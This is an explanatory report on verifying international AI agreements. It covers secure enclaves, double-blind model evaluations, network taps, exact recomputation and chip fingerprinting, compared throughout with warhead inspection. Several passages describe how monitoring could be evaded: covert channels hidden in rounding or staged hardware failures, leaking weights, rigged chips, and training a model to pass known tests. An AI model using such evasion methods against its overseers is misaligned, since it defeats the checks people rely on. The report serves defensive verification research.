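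Radioactive decay is random, so even an unaltered detector never gives the same spectrum twice. The researchers divided the differences between each pair of spectra by the amount expected from chance. A result near 1 is normal. They set the alarm threshold at 2 for the first test and 4 for the second. Each test consisted of 100 measurements of a small caesium source with a sodium iodide detector. When they altered the system, 38 of the 100 replays raised an alarm in the first test and 70 in the second.

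With the unaltered system, the first test gave no alarms. The second gave one, on the first measurement, which the researchers attribute to the detector starting up. Their rule was to suspect tampering if any one measurement crossed the threshold, so an inspector following it would have suspected an honest host. This happened even though the second test used the higher threshold to allow for detector drift, and both sequences of measurements took place in the same room within a few hours. A detector that had spent a month in another country would probably drift more.

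Vavrek and colleagues state that authentication "remains an open problem", for reasons that apply beyond their own test. The host may have time alone with the equipment and the resources of a state. Nobody can list every change it might make, and random testing exposes a change only if the test happens to trigger it. Their caesium source could not reveal a hidden function that responded only to plutonium, the same gap that Karpius and Williams had found in tests with reference samples. Testing with plutonium and uranium would help, but it would make the inspection more difficult.

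Information barriers make replay testing harder still. The designers of TRIS deliberately left few adjustable settings, and a barrier that shows one to six bits leaves little output to compare. The method also assumes that the inspector gets the equipment back, as Sastre proposed. Vavrek and colleagues suggest running different random sequences on several identical copies at once, including copies the parties have set aside for dismantling.

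### Confirming absence

Inspectors under New START, the now-lapsed American–Russian treaty, had a much easier task. The treaty allowed them to use helium-3 neutron detectors connected to commercial counters, primarily to confirm that certain objects on missiles and bombers were not nuclear. If an object contains no plutonium, its neutron count reveals nothing about weapon design, so the inspector can read the number directly, without an information barrier.

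The inspecting country could also bring its own equipment. According to Vavrek and colleagues, it sent the equipment 30 days ahead, and the host could spend eight hours partly dismantling it with an inspector present. The host then stored it between uses. Inspectors authenticated the counter mainly by checking that it responded to a known radioactive source. This basic test did little to detect changes in the counter's software, but the whole system was far simpler than a template machine.

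Even when a detector works correctly, finding no radiation is weaker evidence against a uranium weapon than against a plutonium one, because highly enriched uranium emits few neutrons and shielding can block its gamma rays. A test for absence also can't show that the object a state is about to dismantle is really a warhead. To confirm that, the inspector has to measure something secret with equipment that hides the measurement, and someone has to vouch for that equipment.

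## Secure enclaves in existing AI chips

Cloud companies already sell a service called confidential computing, which runs a customer's program inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip that hides its contents from whoever operates the machine. The chip also signs an attestation, a statement of which program it has loaded, and the chip's manufacturer vouches for the signature. The industry developed confidential computing for commercial customers with sensitive data, but it is the closest thing on the market to an information barrier for AI.

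Nvidia's H100 was the first AI chip to support confidential computing, and Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the feature for the two generations since. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, treats confidential computing as one of two ways to check compliance with rules on AI computations. Its main advantage is that it could be deployed quickly, because some of the leading chips already support it.

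### From agreed code to a result

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for an inspector to learn how a host's model scores on a set of test questions without the inspector seeing the model or the host seeing the questions.

Both sides first inspect the program that will run the enclave and note its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. The machine then loads the program, and the chip hashes the software as it starts. The enclave creates a fresh pair of encryption keys, and the chip signs the hashes and the public key with a separate key that never leaves the chip. Each side checks the signature with the manufacturer and compares the hashes with the ones it expects.

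If everything matches, the host encrypts the model weights so that only this enclave can read them, and the inspector does the same with the questions. The program puts the questions to the model and releases a single combined result. When the enclave shuts down, it loses the keys to its memory, so nobody can read what remains there.

The hash check resembles the one in TRIS, and losing the keys has the same effect as the security watchdog cutting the power. But the enclave also has to hide the inspector's secrets from the host. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives two reasons: a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a host that knew the questions could train its model to pass.

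An H100 relies on a server processor with its own enclave, such as one from Intel or AMD. Software in that enclave has to check the H100 before sending it any secrets. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) explains that the software sends the H100 a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report, and receives a signed report. The report contains 64 measurements, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues), and the software compares them with reference values from Nvidia. After that, the two chips encrypt the data they exchange.

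### The 2024 pilot

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, tried the method in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, who took part, described the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. They believed it was the first practical test of H100 enclaves for an AI evaluation across two organisations.

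In a real evaluation, Anthropic would want to hide its model, and the institute would want to hide its test questions. For the pilot, both used public stand-ins. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small, old language model, and the institute supplied five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio. The computation ran GPT-2 on those rows.

Each organisation put its asset on its own server, along with a fabricated version in the same format. A researcher could write the test program using only the fabricated versions, then submit it with rules on what data the program could take in and release. Reviewers at both organisations read the code and signed it. The servers then sent the actual assets over an encrypted channel to an enclave that combined an H100 with an AMD processor on Microsoft's cloud. Nvidia and Microsoft ran the services that checked the enclave's attestation. Only the researcher who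 had proposed the test received the result.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, and the people on the call spent nearly all of that time reaching agreement. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants wanted a simpler way to see that the enclave was sound, like the padlock icon in a web browser.

The pilot left out most of the difficult parts:

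- Neither side put a real secret at risk.
- The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.
- The participants did not try a cluster of enclaves, where the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model.
- Their account describes no attempt to defeat the enclave, because they were studying how two organisations approve a joint computation.

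Harack writes that the approach "could be applied at scale today", but the participants claimed less. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the pilot as useful practice that missed the central goal of having two organisations protect their actual confidential assets.

### A test with real secrets

OpenMined and a new set of partners reached that goal in 2026. In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights and without Google seeing their questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) give the technical details in *Double Blind Evals*. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used questions that no model had processed before, from a benchmark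 run by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions about harmful content. AVERI's test ran on a single H100 with an Intel processor in Google's cloud.

AVERI received the model's answers in encrypted form, decrypted them and judged them itself. The answers contain far more information than a green light, but they probably revealed little that Google wanted to keep secret, since any customer can question the model and read its answers.

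The code was a harder problem. In 2024 everyone could read all of it, but Google's code for running Gemini is a trade secret, and an evaluator's code may be one too. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code if the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. These are elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that cannot send data out of the enclave. The owner's secret is how it combines them. But Gemini relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too long to replace. AVERI knew this and accepted a system that it could not fully inspect.

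Google also owned the model and ran the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders cannot rebuild it and get the same hash, because the build requires private signing keys. The weights stayed in Google's cloud throughout, so the evaluators needed the enclave's protection more than Google did. Warhead inspectors were in much the same position when the host supplied and operated the equipment.

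Enclaves also have a version of the warhead-in-a-box problem, because testing a model in one does not show that customers are using the same model. Schnabl and colleagues would also run the customers' model in an enclave, and that enclave would stop if the model's hash differed from the audited model's. *Attestable Audit* (2026) has a similar design. An auditing program inside one enclave certifies some property of the hidden weights, such as how well the model resists malicious instructions planted in its input. Servers elsewhere then report the hash of the weights they load, so anyone can check a server's weights against the certificate. *PAL*M* (2026) extends this kind of attestation to training and training data.

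These designs work only if companies run their models in enclaves. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the main suppliers' services and found that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any that use enclaves. Google offers enclaves on some rented machines, but not through the interface customers normally use to query its models.

### What an enclave costs to run

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon enclaves that had no AI chip. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small public model, with 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 for an AI chip without an enclave.

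| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, with enclave | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor, no enclave | $2.61 |
| AI chip, no enclave | $0.12 |

The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost, and running the model without an AI chip multiplied it by another 22. The enclave's limited memory also forced the researchers to compress the model, which then scored 51.4 per cent on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed version on the AI chip. An inspector would therefore have tested a slightly worse model than the one a company would deploy. The protocol can prove that the compressed copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike.

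Enclaves on AI chips reduce throughput much less. Chrapek (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a loss of 4 to 8 per cent on the H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a loss of 11.5 to 20.2 per cent when many requests arrive at once. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of only 1 to 3 per cent with careful configuration but 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai, which gives them some interest in reporting a low figure, though they published the high one too.

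A 20 per cent loss means using 25 per cent more chips for the same work. That hardly matters for an occasional audit, but it would be a serious expense if an agreement required every workload in a large data centre to run in an enclave. The largest models also need many chips at once. Trask and colleagues name clusters of enclaves as their next step, and Nvidia advertises enclaves that cover a whole rack of its newest chips.

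### Relying on the manufacturer

Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave moves much of a user's trust from the machine's operator to the manufacturer, so that the two would have to collude to cheat the user. A hospital renting computers can reasonably assume that they won't, but rival states have less reason to. Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American companies, so a Chinese inspector would have to believe that the US government could not obtain their keys or influence their firmware. An American inspector looking at Huawei's chips would have the same worry about the Chinese government.

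Nvidia burns a unique private key into each H100 and issues the certificate that identifies the chip as genuine. Nertney says the company destroys every other copy of the private key during manufacture, but an inspector has no way to confirm this. Anyone who held such a key, or the one Nvidia uses to sign certificates, could produce a convincing attestation with a valid certificate on a machine with no working enclave.

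Nvidia also writes and signs all the firmware on the chip, and Intel and AMD keep the lowest layers of their own software closed. Trask and colleagues see some protection in these layers being the same for every user of the processor, since an operator cannot rig them against one victim. Like Los Alamos's blind purchases, this does not protect against a function hidden in every copy.

Outsiders have had limited success in examining the H100. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, had to infer much of its security system from patents and intercepted messages. They tried to read about 4.2 million addresses that control the chip or report its status. With confidential computing switched on, nearly all returned zero, but 1,042 still gave a value, and Nvidia publishes no full list of what these addresses do. The researchers also found that how long some memory transfers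 took could reveal their size, a side channel much like the short wait before a warhead barrier's green light. They could not assess one of the six data routes between the processor and the H100 because the software was closed. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

An inspector could not check an H100 under a microscope the way one could check Kütt and Glaser's 6502. Harack, Trager and colleagues consider it infeasible to verify the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip, and note that techniques that might do so would destroy the chip. Inspectors could destroy only a random sample, but they would also need the true design for comparison, and manufacturers guard their designs closely. Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip to its design as an open research problem. They would like manufacturers to adopt open, heavily vetted security designs. Even then, Harack, Trager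 and colleagues expect new chips to take several years to make up a meaningful share of the total.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from different manufacturers. This reduces the inspector's risk of accepting a false result but increases the host's risk of leaking its weights. If two enclaves each had an independent 5 per cent chance of being compromised, a false result would have a 0.25 per cent chance of getting past the inspector, because both enclaves would have to be compromised. The weights would have a 9.75 per cent chance of leaking, because one compromised enclave would be enough.

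### When the host owns the building

Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated protections of this kind. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice, repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and adds that the company plans no fix. Nvidia's white paper puts "basic" physical attacks in scope but excludes sophisticated ones. The H100 depends on the server processor beside it, so a break in that processor's enclave also undermines the H100's protection.

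This policy makes sense for cloud computing, where a company caught tampering with its customers' machines could lose its business. In an inspection, the host may be a state that keeps the chips in its own building for years. Harack, Trager and colleagues therefore assume that both sides would inspect all the hardware and then monitor it continuously. This raises the same custody problem as the UK–Norway exercises.

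Harack concludes that enclaves are probably adequate for work of low to medium sensitivity, such as commercial models, but that nobody should assume they can protect state secrets. Their designers did not set out to stop a great power, and Harack thinks it might be "foolhardy" to expect enclaves to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. For the most sensitive work, Harack suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Other researchers are developing cryptographic proofs that need no trusted chip.

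Data sensitivity is a good guide to the host's risk, but the inspector's risk depends more on what the host would gain by cheating. A company with an ordinary commercial model might have few secrets worth a foreign government's effort and still badly want the model to pass a safety test. If the machine is in that company's own data centre, the inspector needs the enclave to withstand attacks by the company itself.

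## Network taps and a sealed auditing environment

An inspector who cannot trust the protections inside an AI chip can monitor the data going in and out of it. The most complete plan for doing this is *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Cankaya asked readers to point out its mistakes. The draft assumes the hardest case, in which the host and the inspector are rival states, each colluding with its own technology companies.

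Network taps, devices that copy or fingerprint the traffic on a data link, would collect evidence continuously. An auditing environment, an isolated set of computers inside the host's data centre, would later examine a small sample of it and release only an agreed verdict. Cankaya cites CIVET and TRIS, the American template systems, as precedents for the auditing environment. Those systems erase their measurements after use, but in Cankaya's plan the host keeps the data. The inspector can then re-examine old records with better software, and a cheating host has to guess what that software will look for.

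### From a customer's question to a verdict

Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot. The question travels over a tapped link to a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips, and the answer returns over the same link. The tap copies both as part of a stream of bytes that also includes other customers' requests, file transfers and engineers' log-in sessions. It divides the stream into groups of packets, the small units in which networks carry data, and computes a hash of each group.

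Each hash is a commitment, typically 32 bytes long regardless of how much data it covers. Nobody can recover the customer's question from it, and the host cannot later find a different question with the same hash.

The inspector receives only the hashes. The host receives them too and recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap sent nothing else. The tap adds no timestamps, because a rigged tap could hide a message in their last digits. Instead, both sides record when each hash arrives.

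The host must keep the original traffic or be able to reproduce it. It also writes a manifest, a list of which hashes cover which files, so the inspector can choose between, for example, a chatbot's answer and a file download. The auditing environment can check any entry in the manifest, so the inspector doesn't have to trust it.

A hash hides data only if nobody can guess what the data were. Chatbots often send their answers one token at a time, and a typical model has about 200,000 tokens to choose from. Cankaya and colleagues, who describe the tap in more detail, note that if each hash covered a single token, an inspector could hash all 200,000 and match the results to recover the whole answer. They calculate that in a month one specialised chip could guess up to about seven tokens of ordinary text hashed together, so they suggest sending at least ten at a time, or hashing many packets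 together. Glaser and colleagues solved the same problem on their punched card by adding random padding.

Some time later, the inspector picks a hash at random and sends it into the auditing environment. The host has to supply the matching data, the manifest entries and a record of how it ran the model. The auditing environment contains at least three small clusters of computers. The host trusts one, the inspector trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. All of them receive the same inputs, and each works through the same steps:

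1. It hashes the data and compares the result with the hash that the inspector sent.
2. It reassembles the packets into the customer's question and the model's answer.
3. It runs the declared model on the question and compares the new answer with the recorded one.
4. It checks the workload against the rules, for instance whether the model is on an approved list. (Rules about what an answer says require AI software to judge it.)

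The clusters then compare verdicts, and a result leaves the sealed environment only if they agree. If nothing is wrong, the output could be only the hashes the inspector sent in. Otherwise, it could also identify which of those hashes cover the suspicious data.

A host that cannot produce matching data fails the check outright. If the data match but the recomputed answer differs, the host may have lied about how it ran the model, or a technical fault may have caused the difference. If the clusters disagree, the sealed environment releases nothing and an investigation follows. A host could therefore block an unfavourable verdict by rigging its own cluster, but it would attract attention each time.

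### Doing without a mutually trusted chip

Cankaya writes that three decades of research on warhead inspection have not produced mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely simple chips. A saboteur can alter a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon during manufacture, which leaves the layout unchanged and is nearly impossible to detect with an electron microscope. In Cankaya's plan, each side therefore relies only on its own computers, but both sides have to trust the optical equipment that connects them and the physical security around it.

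The simplest of these parts is a fibre splitter, made by fusing glass fibres so that light from one passes into two. It has no electronics, and either side can examine it under a microscope or send it to a laboratory. The tap belongs to the inspector, but every hash it sends passes through a splitter, which gives the host an identical copy.

The inspector's challenges enter the auditing environment through a one-way fibre link, which has a laser only at the sending end and a receiver only at the receiving end. The host also monitors the fibre for light travelling in the wrong direction.

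A rigged tap could send the correct hashes and still leak secrets through small changes in the timing or wavelength of the light. To prevent this, the host turns the light into an electrical signal and then back into new light, which it sends out in batches or at random times. This removes any pattern hidden in the original light. But the host's converter could change the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the converter's output to the inspector's tap for comparison.

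The host could also hide messages in the addressing information attached to ordinary traffic. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of an outside accomplice who makes 1,000 requests a second and chooses between two port numbers each time, which would carry about 10 megabytes a day. Their gateway overwrites such fields with random numbers. Each side's device commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side can choose the result. TRIS creates its signing key from two secret numbers in much the same way.

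Rerunning a large AI model takes a powerful processor, which the inspector may not trust. Cankaya proposes that a small, trusted computer send the question to a powerful chip, withhold the answer that the host recorded, and compare the two answers itself. A rigged chip then cannot simply return the recorded answer. This improves on Los Alamos's NG-AMS, in which a small microcontroller passed on whatever result the Windows computer sent it. However, the host supplies the question and could hide the desired answer inside it for a rigged chip to find.

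Comparing outputs also fails if the clusters share a flaw, so the clusters need different hardware, software and suppliers. Cankaya acknowledges that an attacker can build a copy of the whole system, practise on it in private, and then use only the attacks that worked. Even so, each real attack would have to defeat every layer at once and leave outputs that looked normal.

### How many checks the inspector needs

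The auditing environment examines only a small sample of the traffic. Let p be the share of records that are false and n the number that the inspector checks at random. A single check misses the cheating with probability 1 − p, because it lands on a genuine record. All n checks miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore:

detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n

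If 0.1 per cent of the records are false and the inspector makes 3,000 checks, the chance of catching the host is 1 − 0.999^3,000, or about 95 per cent.

| Random checks | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% |

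The formula does not include the total number of records, so 3,000 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. Warhead inspectors could not take advantage of this with perhaps ten copies of a barrier to choose from.

The formula assumes that the host commits to its records before learning which ones the inspector will check, and that every check of a false record exposes it. If the auditing software detected only half of the false records it examined, 3,000 checks would catch the host 78 per cent of the time, and the inspector would need about 6,000 to get back to 95 per cent.

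Cankaya treats the host as what cryptographers call a covert adversary, someone who cheats only if they expect to remain undetected. One failed check is enough to expose the host, so the inspector does not have to find every false record.

Sampling works poorly against rare violations. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips handles about 17 billion requests a day. If one request in a million broke the rules, there would be about 17,000 violations a day, but an inspector making 3,000 checks daily would have only about a two in three chance of finding even one in a year. Sampling may be acceptable for a rule about which models a company runs for its customers, because a violation would affect a large share of the traffic. It is much less reassuring for a ban on helping to design weapons, which a host could break in a single conversation.

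### Repeating the computation exactly

Recomputation works best if an honest host's answer is exactly the same the second time. On AI chips it often seems to differ, because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the first 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000. The same happens with the other 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds the total of 1,008 to 1,010. An AI chip divides enormous sums among many small units, and the order of the additions can vary with the type of chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together).

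*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested whether the differences between repeated runs of the same model on the same input were random. With the same type of chip, software and settings, the results usually matched to the last bit, even on different A100 chips rented from different companies. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added partial results in whatever order the chip finished them.

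To make its answers reproducible, a host would have to record five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact model weights
- how it divided the model among chips
- the versions of all software, including any custom code
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes while the model is running, and recording it normally takes one whole number per step.

The inspector does not need the same type of chip. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step on several Nvidia chips, and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small public model. In one test, it matched all 71 million intermediate values from one of the model's attention blocks, which relate each token to the others. It also made no errors on the other main type of block on any of the four chips tested. But the program does not yet imitate a mixture of experts, a more complicated structure that most leading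 models now use.

The host can store only a hash of one set of those intermediate values, taken from near the end of the computation. The hash would almost certainly be different if anything earlier had changed.

Exact matching matters because tolerating small differences would let the host hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the host could then hide about 40 megabits a second in the answers from a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

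Rounding errors can also help the inspector, because their pattern depends on how the host ran the model. If a host added an undeclared request to a batch of 12, the larger batch might change the last digits of the other answers. But Cankaya found that neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, sometimes gave identical results, and that batch size made no difference when the models were reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

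The amount of computing needed looks manageable. Cankaya estimates that three large server processors could provide the raw computing power to recheck 3,200 requests a day for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Imitating the rounding would take at least ten times as many processors, or about 30. At the high end, checking 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each would take at least 2,750 processors.

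These experiments did not cover training, which is a harder case. During training, the chips also calculate how to adjust each weight and then combine their results across the cluster, and both steps can add numbers in an unpredictable order. Developers can use software that fixes the order, and Cankaya notes that some leading developers already prefer it because it makes training more stable. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses an ordinary processor to reproduce exactly the matrix multiplications that an Nvidia chip performs during training or inference. Those multiplications are most of the computation, but a complete replay also has to reproduce the way the chips combine their results.

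Baker and colleagues discuss rerunning random segments of training and accepting an approximate match. They warn that a host might be able to fake records of a training run that never happened, so the inspector would need further tests. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang say that no technical means of verifying training exists. Taps and recomputation are therefore closer to checking which model answered a customer than to enforcing a limit on training, even though such a limit is one of the rules states might most want to agree on.

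### Where to put the taps and the auditing computers

Cankaya's plan puts taps on the links between a group of chips and the outside. Baker and colleagues would instead tap links inside the cluster, between racks, servers or possibly individual chips, and record a random sample of the traffic. Internal taps could detect an undeclared workload directly, while external taps detect its results only when they leave the group. But internal links carry far more data, most of it arrays of intermediate numbers that mean little without the text the model was processing. A tap between racks also misses traffic that stays inside one rack, as Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*.

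A large training run spans many racks, so a boundary around a few hundred chips does not suit it. The inspector would have to draw the boundary around the whole training cluster or tap the busy links inside it.

Baker and colleagues treat taps as one of six largely independent layers of verification. The others are security features in AI chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Both sides would vet the taps, which would have a simple, open design. The host would supervise their manufacture, scan them and take apart a random sample. This resembles the approach of Los Alamos's third-generation system, and it depends on the mutual trust in electronics that Cankaya tries to avoid.

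Baker and colleagues suggest analysing the data in "trusted clusters", which could be outside the host's data centre. The inspector would supply and operate the computers. The host would control the room around them, block radio signals, search people as they left and limit how much information came out.

Harack and colleagues propose doing the checking at a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. A single site is easier to guard than an auditing environment in every data centre, but the host has to let its secrets leave its own building. Cankaya would keep the secrets, including encrypted copies, on the host's premises, but concedes that each extra auditing environment is another place where information could leak. A neutral site seems better suited to occasional work, such as testing a new model before release, because the host would have to move only a few files. Daily checks of customer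 traffic would require a constant flow of private data to the site.

### What engineers have built

Nobody has yet demonstrated the full system, but the hardware company Amodo Design has measured some of the parts. Its *Network Traffic Hashing* describes an attempt to use a single 32-core server to hash all the traffic on a link carrying 400 gigabits a second, a common speed in AI data centres.

Smaller packets were harder to keep up with because they require more hashes per second. The fastest methods matched the link's speed when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but no method did when they were 512 bytes or smaller. Amodo Design also tried Nvidia's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor, which reached only about 162 gigabits a second. A server on every link would be bulky and expensive in a data centre with more than 10,000 links to monitor, so Amodo expects that some verification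 plans will need specialised chips.

The fastest methods, SipHash and AES-GMAC, pose a further difficulty because both use a secret key. Cankaya's plan requires the host to recompute every hash, so the host would need the key. Neither method was designed to stop someone who holds the key from finding other data that produce the same hash. BLAKE3, the only method in the live tests that does not need a secret key, kept up only when packets were 9,000 bytes.

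A reconfigurable chip might solve the speed problem. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one costing about $4,000 could compute SHA-3, a standard hash that needs no key, at about 410 gigabits a second using roughly 13 per cent of its capacity. Amodo has left such a prototype for future work.

The gateway that cleans the traffic exists as a design and a Python simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, less than a two-thousandth of the speed of a typical link at the edge of a data centre. Parts of the gateway have better precedents. Researchers at Rice University used a programmable switch to remove hidden messages from network traffic, and the German stock exchange has used 60 commercial devices to tap and timestamp its trading traffic. But the Rice switch had to satisfy only one owner, and Cankaya knows of no version built into fixed circuits, which would be harder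 to attack.

Storage seems affordable. For a data centre with 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the host would have to keep at most 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. They put this at less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost.

Amodo has also prototyped a simpler measure that limits how fast servers can exchange data. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that such limits affected training and inference differently in experiments, so they might prevent large-scale training while still allowing a company to serve its customers. The limits would not show which model the company was running, but they might provide partial verification while exact replay of training remains infeasible.

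### Telling errors from cheating

When a recomputed answer doesn't match the original, the inspector can't tell why from the result alone. The host may have cheated, a stray particle may have flipped a bit in the original computation, or the auditing software may have made an error. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A host that can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction has less reason to fear being caught, but an agreement would soon collapse if the inspector treated every malfunction as a violation.

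Suppose that one check in 10,000 fails by accident. An inspector making 3,000 checks a day would then see about nine failures a month from an honest host. A host that falsified 0.1 per cent of its records would add about 90 more, which would be obvious, but one that falsified 0.01 per cent would add only about nine, for a total of 18. An honest host would have 18 or more failures in less than 1 per cent of months, so the inspector would have grounds for suspicion but could not show that any particular failure was cheating, because the host could plausibly call each one an accident.

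Rerunning a failed check would reveal a temporary fault in the auditing environment, but not one in the original computation. The sealed environment also makes faults harder to diagnose, as secure mode did in the early plutonium systems. A deliberate fault can carry one bit of information to the inspector, so Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on a maximum fault rate.

Cankaya proposes extensive testing before the system is deployed, to learn which errors are common and what causes them. The host and the inspector would also agree in advance on a procedure for disclosing more and more detail until they could tell whether a failure was due to error or malice. The draft does not specify the procedure, partly because it is a political question. The evidence would still exist, because the host would have kept the original data and could not alter them without failing the hash check.

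### Computations that leave no trace at the tap

Taps are useful only if the host cannot get data out by another route. A server could send signals through radio emissions, sound or the power supply to a receiver elsewhere in the building. Cankaya would surround the machines with shielding, filters and jammers, but does not expect them to block everything, and aims instead to keep hidden channels below about a kilobit per second. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. The auditing environment needs much stricter protection because the inspector's own computers process the host's secrets there, and a leak of just a few bits could matter. The environment may occupy only three server racks, so guards can watch it more closely than an entire data centre.

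A slow channel could still carry the result of a secret computation, such as a short answer to a military question. Cankaya and colleagues describe how a host could do this without a special transmitter, by pretending its hardware had failed partway through an answer and using the stopping point as a code. At a normal failure rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips could send about a kilobit a day this way, or roughly 150 letters of text. They conclude that the inspector also needs evidence of how busy the chips were, since a cluster fully occupied with declared work has no capacity for anything else.

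Memory wipes could provide some of that evidence. The inspector has the host fill a machine's memory with data generated from a random number, then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations. The host has about a thousandth of a second to reply, too little time to regenerate the data. If the replies are correct, the memory has almost no room for anything else, so a hidden model or unfinished computation could not have survived the wipe.

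Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a demonstration of a wiping program on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The program overwrote more than 1,900 of the computer's 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all of an attached drive. The company estimates from tests on a server with Nvidia H200 chips that wiping one tray of the newer GB200 system, excluding its disks, would take about 43 minutes. Wiping the disks as well could take more than 24 hours, which is too long for frequent use. The company is considering wiping the disks in parallel or keeping storage separate from the trays.

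None of these methods can find a data centre that the host never declared, a problem that Cankaya and colleagues leave out of their design. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of AI chips from the factory until they are destroyed, so that nobody could secretly assemble a large cluster. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would provide independent checks. The tracking would have to cover chips that companies bought before the agreement, and a state that makes its own chips could also try to hide a factory.

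## Measuring chips and workloads without reading their data

A working AI chip, like a warhead, has measurable by-products. It draws current, gives off heat, takes time to fetch data and exchanges traffic with neighbouring chips. An inspector can measure these without handling customers' questions or model weights, which a network tap has to copy or hash. Researchers have used such measurements to test which chip is in a machine, limit its ability to join a large training run, and judge whether it is currently training a model.

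### Identifying a chip by its delays

Most AI chips are GPUs, processors originally designed for graphics. A GPU has dozens or hundreds of small processing units that share a memory, and each unit takes a slightly different time to reach each part of it. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses these delays to identify a rented GPU without the manufacturer's keys that secure enclaves depend on.

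To map delays, their program runs on one processing unit at a time, fetches data from a fixed set of memory locations and counts the clock cycles until each item arrives. On an RTX 5090, a fetch took around 360 cycles, and a unit's delay typically varied by only 0.09 cycles over six hours of heavy use.

The study covered five GPUs, each a different model. The identity test compared the RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000, and the software assigned all 358 processing units to the correct chip. But a host that wanted to swap chips would probably use another of the same model. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) reports a test of that case with two L40s. Their average delays were nearly the same, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but their delay patterns differed enough for software to tell them apart every time.

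An inspector would still have to choose how high a correlation counts as a match. These samples leave a wide range to choose from, since repeated maps of the RTX 5090 had a correlation of at least 0.9997 (1 is a perfect match), while maps of the two L40s had a correlation of only 0.63. But two chips are far too few to estimate how often a pair among 100,000 would look alike.

The delays also show the type of chip. A B200 consists of two joined pieces of silicon, and fetching data across the join took 308 cycles instead of 278. An older V100 showed no such division.

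Alpay and Alpay checked location by timing replies to computers at known places. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes 0.79 milliseconds there and back must come from within 79 kilometres. Replies to 168 computers placed the B200 within 44 kilometres of its declared data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. A looser test with 30 computers could not rule out Reykjavik as the location of a machine in Sofia. The host can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so timing can show that a machine is near but not that it is far away.

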